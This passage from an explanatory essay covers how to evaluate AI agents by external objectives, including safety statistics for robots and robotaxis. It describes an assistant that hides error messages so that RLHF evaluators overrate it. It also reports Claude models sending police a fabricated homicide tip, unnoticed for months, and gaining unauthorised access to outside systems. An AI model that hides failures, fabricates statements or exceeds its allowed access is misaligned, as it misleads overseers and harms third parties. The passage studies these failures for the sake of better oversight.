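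The same arithmetic applies to Waymo's results by city. Three of its areas have had no crash with a serious injury or death. In each, the upper bound on Waymo's rate of such crashes is $3/E$ times the human rate, where $E$ is the human rate times the miles Waymo has driven there.

| Area | Million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Upper bound, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
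| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |

The published chart shows a 100 percent reduction for all three. In Los Angeles, that reflects a substantial difference from human drivers. In Atlanta, cars that crashed as often as human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of the same clean record. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company on an earlier stage of the Atlanta record, when human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes and its cars had none. At that stage, cars that matched the human crash rate would have had a 30 percent chance of a clean record.

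Deaths are rarer still. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is lower. That is nearly as far as Waymo had driven in total.

Robot arms have much shorter records. With the added safety layer, four of the six models that Zhu and colleagues tested caused no harm on the physical robot, but there were only 13 physical tasks. Even if each model attempted every task three times, 39 harmless runs would leave an upper bound of nearly 8 percent on the rate of harm. The tasks were deliberately dangerous, so this bound does not describe ordinary work.

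The $3/n$ rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. If visitors report only half of their injuries, the bound doubles. If a nurse checks a random tenth of the go-aheads, only those count as trials, and one robot would need 5.7 years to supply 30,000 checked go-aheads. Ten identical robots would bring that back to 208 days.

The trials must also resemble future use, and after a software update they may no longer do so. Strictly, the count of trials should restart with each new version of the control rule. Nobody could run a fleet that way, so engineers carry over the old evidence by arguing that the particular change cannot have made the robot more dangerous. The bound is then no more reliable than that argument.

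### Simulated trials and near misses

Simulation makes trials cheap, and it lets the tester concentrate on the situations where harm is likely. The overall risk is a sum over situations $s$:

$$p=\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{harm}\mid s).$$

Observation in the real building can show how often a dangerous scene occurs, and simulation can show how often the robot hits someone in it. Suppose cameras show that in 1 of every 200 ambiguous go-aheads, someone steps out of a doorway into the robot's path, and that the simulated robot hits the person in 2 percent of such scenes. The risk of a doorway collision is then 1 in 10,000 per ambiguous go-ahead. A computer could simulate 10,000 doorway scenes overnight, while the real robot would take 38 years to meet that many and would hurt people in some of them.

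The simulation gives the speed at which the robot hits someone, and contact tests can then measure how hard it strikes at that speed.

All this assumes that simulated visitors move as real ones do, that the simulated range sensor makes the same errors as the real one, and that the list of situations is complete. More runs don't correct a mistake in these assumptions. A million harmless runs put the risk below 3 in a million only for the simulated corridor. Engineers could test how far to trust that figure for the real corridor by pushing a dummy out of a real doorway a few dozen times and comparing the robot's speed at contact with the simulation's prediction.

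Counting near misses is another way to shorten the trial, because they happen much more often than injuries. If 1 in 100 go-aheads ends in a near miss, 3,000 go-aheads will produce about 30, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate. To turn that rate into a risk of injury, the hospital needs to know how many near misses there are for each injury. To show from its own trial that fewer than 1 in 100 near misses ends in an injury, it would need about 300 near misses with no injuries, which would take about 30,000 go-aheads. Counting near misses therefore saves time only if the ratio comes from another source, such as older robots or a simulation.

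A borrowed ratio can be badly wrong. In the human figures that Waymo uses, about 1 in 18 injury crashes involves a death or serious injury. By that ratio, about ten of the 183 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars would have been serious, but only three were. Using the ratio would have made the cars look more dangerous than they are. A ratio taken from a light delivery robot could instead make a heavy one that brushes past people just as often look safer than it is.

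The ratio of near misses to injuries can also change with the design. A robot that passes people closely but slowly may have more near misses and fewer injuries than one that keeps its distance at high speed, so a designer who minimised near misses could choose the robot that injures more people.

Finally, the hospital needs a camera on the corridor wall or an observer who can see people's feet to detect near misses throughout the trial. Searching the robot's log for range readings that drop and then rise is not enough, because the collision with the visitor's ankle produced the same pattern and would be counted as a near miss.

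## What does an external objective cost, and when does it mislead?

A robot's own log costs the hospital almost nothing, while nurses' checks and corridor cameras cost money every day. But the checks and cameras produce results that people outside engineering can use. For example, a patients' committee can decide whether one injury in 10,000 trips is acceptable.

The hospital can also use injuries and deliveries per hour to fairly compare machines that work differently, or a machine with a human porter. Suppose one robot loses reward when its range sensor reads a short distance, and another when it passes within a metre of anyone its cameras recognise. Rewards of 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other don't show which robot is better, because the units differ.

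An external score also does not depend on what the agent can sense. Suppose the hospital fits the robot with a bumper that registers twelve collisions a month, all of which the robot used to miss. The robot's own monthly collision count rises from zero to twelve, but the corridors are no more dangerous and the hospital's injury count stays the same.

### What the hospital pays

To improve a design, the hospital needs a model of how the robot's actions lead to injuries. An engineer can measure braking distance in an afternoon, but estimating how often a close pass makes a frail patient fall takes incident records, trials and some guesswork.

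Feedback is also slow. A score based on range readings can change many times a second, while injuries may be months apart. By the earlier calculations, it would take tens of thousands of harmless trials to show that injuries are rare.

Engineers cannot tell from a bad score alone which part failed. Suppose the score of the robot that goes ahead in corridors and stops in wards drops from 0.866 to 0.816. The risk in corridors may have doubled to 0.2 percent, in which case the robot should stop there too. Or stalled lifts may have lengthened the average wait in wards from 2 minutes to about 3.6, in which case the lifts need repair. Engineers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the share of time with someone hurt, but they would still need the robot's internal measurements to tell a faulty sensor from faulty brakes.

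The robot also cannot check its own score while it is running, only whether conditions resemble those of the trial. In the hospital model, ambiguous readings occur about six times in an hour of deliveries. Fifteen in one hour would happen by chance less than once in 500 hours, so the robot could then slow down and call staff. This check would detect a crowd, but not a ward that had filled with frailer patients.

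The evaluation also depends on the observer. A nurse and a visitor may want opposite rules in the same corridor, so anyone who publishes a score should state whose utilities it uses.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators can also see less than the agent does, the reverse of the hospital robot's situation. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the agent's runs, software fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward.

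Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a run $s$ to the evaluator, who sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log. From the log, the evaluator forms a belief $B$ about which run took place. The run's apparent value is its expected value under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators choose by apparent value, with random errors of the kind used in metric elicitation. If each state always produces the same observation, then even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF selects the control rule with the highest average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, which may not have the highest average true value, $J$.

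A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. Its underestimation error is the reverse. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, both relative to a reference rule, normally the best one by true value:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rule has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent value.
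- **Overjustification:** the rule has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower average true value.

Deceptive inflation does not require intent to deceive. Overjustification can be harmful even though it gives the evaluator a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

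### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its graphics chips. It can attempt this normally or with error messages suppressed. The evaluator reads only the log.

Installing the drivers and stopping is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. A failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4 if the error is in the log, or −5 if the assistant hid it, taking the penalty for hiding to be 1. After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, exactly as if the assistant had stopped there. If the evaluator believes with probability $q$ that such a log conceals a failure, its apparent value is

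$$(1-q)\times 1+q\times(-5)=1-6q.$$

This is higher than the −4 for an open failure whenever $q$ is below 5/6, so hiding errors is the better strategy unless the evaluator is more than 83 percent sure of a cover-up.

The table gives average values for a trusting evaluator ($q=0.5$) when the CUDA installation works half the time, and for a suspicious evaluator ($q=0.9$) when it works one time in ten.

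| Assistant's rule | Trusting: true | Trusting: apparent | Suspicious: true | Suspicious: apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the trusting evaluator, RLHF selects the assistant that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates its runs by 1.5 on average. With the suspicious evaluator, the assistant should stop after the drivers, but the evaluator would take a short log for a cover-up. RLHF therefore selects the assistant that attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs the failure openly. This is overjustification, and it lowers true value by 3.5. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious can therefore replace deceptive inflation with overjustification.

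Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only ways to go wrong in their setting. Suppose the rule that RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal rule is not one that RLHF would select. Then the selected rule must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any rule, the average errors $\bar E^+$ (overestimation) and $\bar E^-$ (underestimation) satisfy

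$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^+-\bar E^-.$$

The selected rule has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal rule, so the left side is larger. Therefore, either overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is. It also depends on a simplified evaluator, although Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

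Incident reports can similarly mislead a hospital that is comparing finished robots if one robot works where injuries go unreported, even though neither robot can hide an injury.

### Can evaluators correct for what they miss?

One remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the evaluator saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four test cases, while RLHF with the evaluator model found it in three.

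They attribute one of those three to luck, because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to determine the answer. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Both outcomes are worth 11. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, valuing success without suppression at 1 and success with suppression at 21 would lead to the same choices, because the average is still 11. An agent trained on those values would suppress errors, and more comparisons of the same logs would not correct it.

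Lang and colleagues prove that when the choices do determine the true values, small errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Such a model is hard to obtain, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

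Evaluators could also learn more about what happened. Lang and colleagues point to work by Mallen and Belrose on mixing a few expensive, fully informed judgements with many cheap, partial ones. The hospital could do this by combining nurses' spot checks with incident reports. Evaluators could also question the agent about what it observed, but they would need a way to get truthful answers, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. Questioning the hospital robot would reveal nothing about the injury, because the robot never detected it.

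### Users who expect different behaviour

A user can also write a bad objective by misunderstanding how the agent will behave. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches, so any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the agent to the unsafe state.

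Mechergui and Sreedharan represent the user's expectations as limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as "never" for a forbidden state. The user would accept a reward if every behaviour they think it could produce meets those limits in their own model of the task. The reward is misspecified if some behaviour that is optimal in the agent's actual situation breaks a limit. The switches example proves that in some cases every reward the user would accept is misspecified.

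That proof depends on the supervisor being able to reward only the pressing of a switch, because rewards attach to actions and the agent cannot act once it reaches an end state. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, an agent that knew what each switch did would press the right one. This favours objectives about outcomes, like Schoppers and Shapiro's.

Outcome-based objectives can still be incomplete, because people tend not to mention things they think cannot happen. Suppose a hospital rewards a robot for fast deliveries but sets no penalty for disrupting chapel services, because staff believe the robot can't open the chapel doors. If it can, it may interrupt a funeral by taking the shortest route.

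Mechergui and Sreedharan's method infers the user's expectations from the reward. It assumes that the software has the user's model of the task and that the user expects optimal behaviour.

1. The software finds the states that no optimal behaviour would visit in the user's model. Any of these might be forbidden.
2. It finds the states that every optimal behaviour would visit. Any of these might be a goal.
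3. It looks for a plan in the real environment that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and reaches all the possible goals.
4. If there is no such plan, it asks the user about the states that stand in the way, and tries again.

In the hospital, the chapel would be on the list of possibly forbidden places because none of the routes the hospital had considered went through it. The robot would avoid the chapel if it could still reach its goals, and would otherwise ask.

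The experiments used five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares. In each, the simulated user was wrong about something, such as which paths were open. The method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.3 questions, depending on the task, and less than five minutes even on the largest grids. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, a method for inferring the reward the user meant, violated about one to six expectations per problem.

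If Mechergui and Sreedharan's method finds a plan, the plan is guaranteed to break none, but only if the method's assumptions hold. The simulated users always answered correctly, and the software had an exact copy of the users' mistaken beliefs. A hospital would struggle to supply that copy, since people seldom know which of their beliefs about a robot are wrong.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

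Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have. In one case, the evaluators overlooked the outcome for more than two months.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder that included a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. It had seen nobody, and the page did not describe a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive",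 but did not rule out submitting forms.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September while reviewing old test transcripts, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not noticed it either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in their records, marked as spam.

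The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs since July, but the company wasn't reviewing them, so better instruments would not have helped. The word "destructive" was also too vague. A false witness statement can waste detectives' time and distress a family without destroying anything, which is why safety analysts prefer to list specific losses.

Anthropic calls the real-world impact of these cases minimal, and Novaknown quotes it as saying the model appeared to be producing example content. There is no sign that the model was trying to look good to its evaluators, so this is a case of evaluators missing an outcome, not deceptive inflation.

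A search of old transcripts for harm can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns Claude models that gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found this set only while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search, but a Claude model reviewing Claude's behaviour may share some of its blind spots.

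### When the score is used for training

An external score is good evidence about an agent partly because nobody has tuned the agent to it. But Schoppers and Shapiro want the objective to guide the design, so the hospital will be tempted to use the same results both to improve the robot and to approve it.

Suppose a designer tries 20 versions of the robot, each of which injures someone in 0.35 percent of go-aheads. The designer tests each version on 1,000 go-aheads and keeps one that injures nobody. By the $3/n$ rule, a clean record of that length supports a risk below 0.3 percent. Any one version has only a 3 percent chance of such a record, but the chance that at least one of the 20 will have it is 46 percent. The robot the designer keeps would be no safer than the others. A learning algorithm may try millions of variations, which makes it far more likely that one will succeed through luck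 or a loophole.

The usual reply is to hold back some evidence for validation. If the hospital tests the chosen robot in a new trial of 1,000 go-aheads, the robot's chance of passing by luck is again 3 percent. The hospital can therefore use the same objective for design and validation, as long as it uses different observations for each.

New trials correct for luck but not for a blind spot that the old and new evidence share. If the trusting evaluator in the CUDA example reads new logs from the assistant that hides errors, the assistant's average apparent value will still be 4.5 and its true value 3. To find the hidden errors, someone has to inspect the computer. Held-back evidence is most useful when it comes from a different source, such as nurses' checks when a robot's designers worked from incident reports.

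Held-back evidence also gets used up. If a nurse's check reveals bruised ankles, the hospital has to fix the robot. That check then becomes part of the design process, so the repaired robot needs a new one. If the hospital keeps making ineffective repairs and repeating the trial until the robot passes, it is in the same position as the designer with 20 versions. It should decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and report the failures with the final result.

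### Which decisions to hand over

Good evidence will still show that most agents are imperfectly aligned with the people they serve. In a December 2025 paper, Herrmann and colleagues ask when someone should delegate to such an agent anyway. Their answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and which decisions and options are available to it (its reach).

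The conditions for delegating every possible decision are very demanding. Even when the person and the agent have the same values, the person must be willing to defer to the agent's expectations about everything. If the person learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least $t$, the person must come to expect at least $t$ too. When their values may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that the agent must also prefer action $a$ to action $b$ whenever the person would prefer $a$ knowing the agent's beliefs and values. Delegating every decision includes delegating the choice between $a$ and $b$ alone, which the agent would otherwise get wrong.

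Delegating one kind of decision can be worthwhile even if the agent would handle others badly. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob can look in another box first and rule out one of the four amounts. But he values each gain or loss by the square root of its size, so he gives large losses too little weight by Alice's standards.

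Bob opens the box if he rules out −$400, as Alice would want. He also opens it if he rules out $25, although the remaining amounts average −$25. Otherwise he leaves it shut, assuming he does so when indifferent. Bob's information would be worth about $29 per box to Alice if he shared her values, but his different values reduce that by about $6, so delegating is worth about $23. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should still delegate when Bob charges a $50 fee, but only because their scoring method also counts correctly refusing a box as a gain. If only money counts, she should pay Bob at most about $23.

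Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, which real AI systems may not do. They also suggest that a person could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but add that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

The result supports only a narrow approval of the hospital's robot, because a robot can be good enough to decide when to go ahead in quiet corridors without being fit to decide which patient gets medicine first. Giving an agent more ways to act can make it more valuable by giving it better options, but it also creates new ways to cause harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 could send the police a false tip only because the test gave it access to live websites, and Anthropic has since removed that access from its internal evaluations until it can confirm its monitoring works. If the hospital later lets its robot send messages to staff, the corridor trials will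 provide no evidence about which messages it will send.
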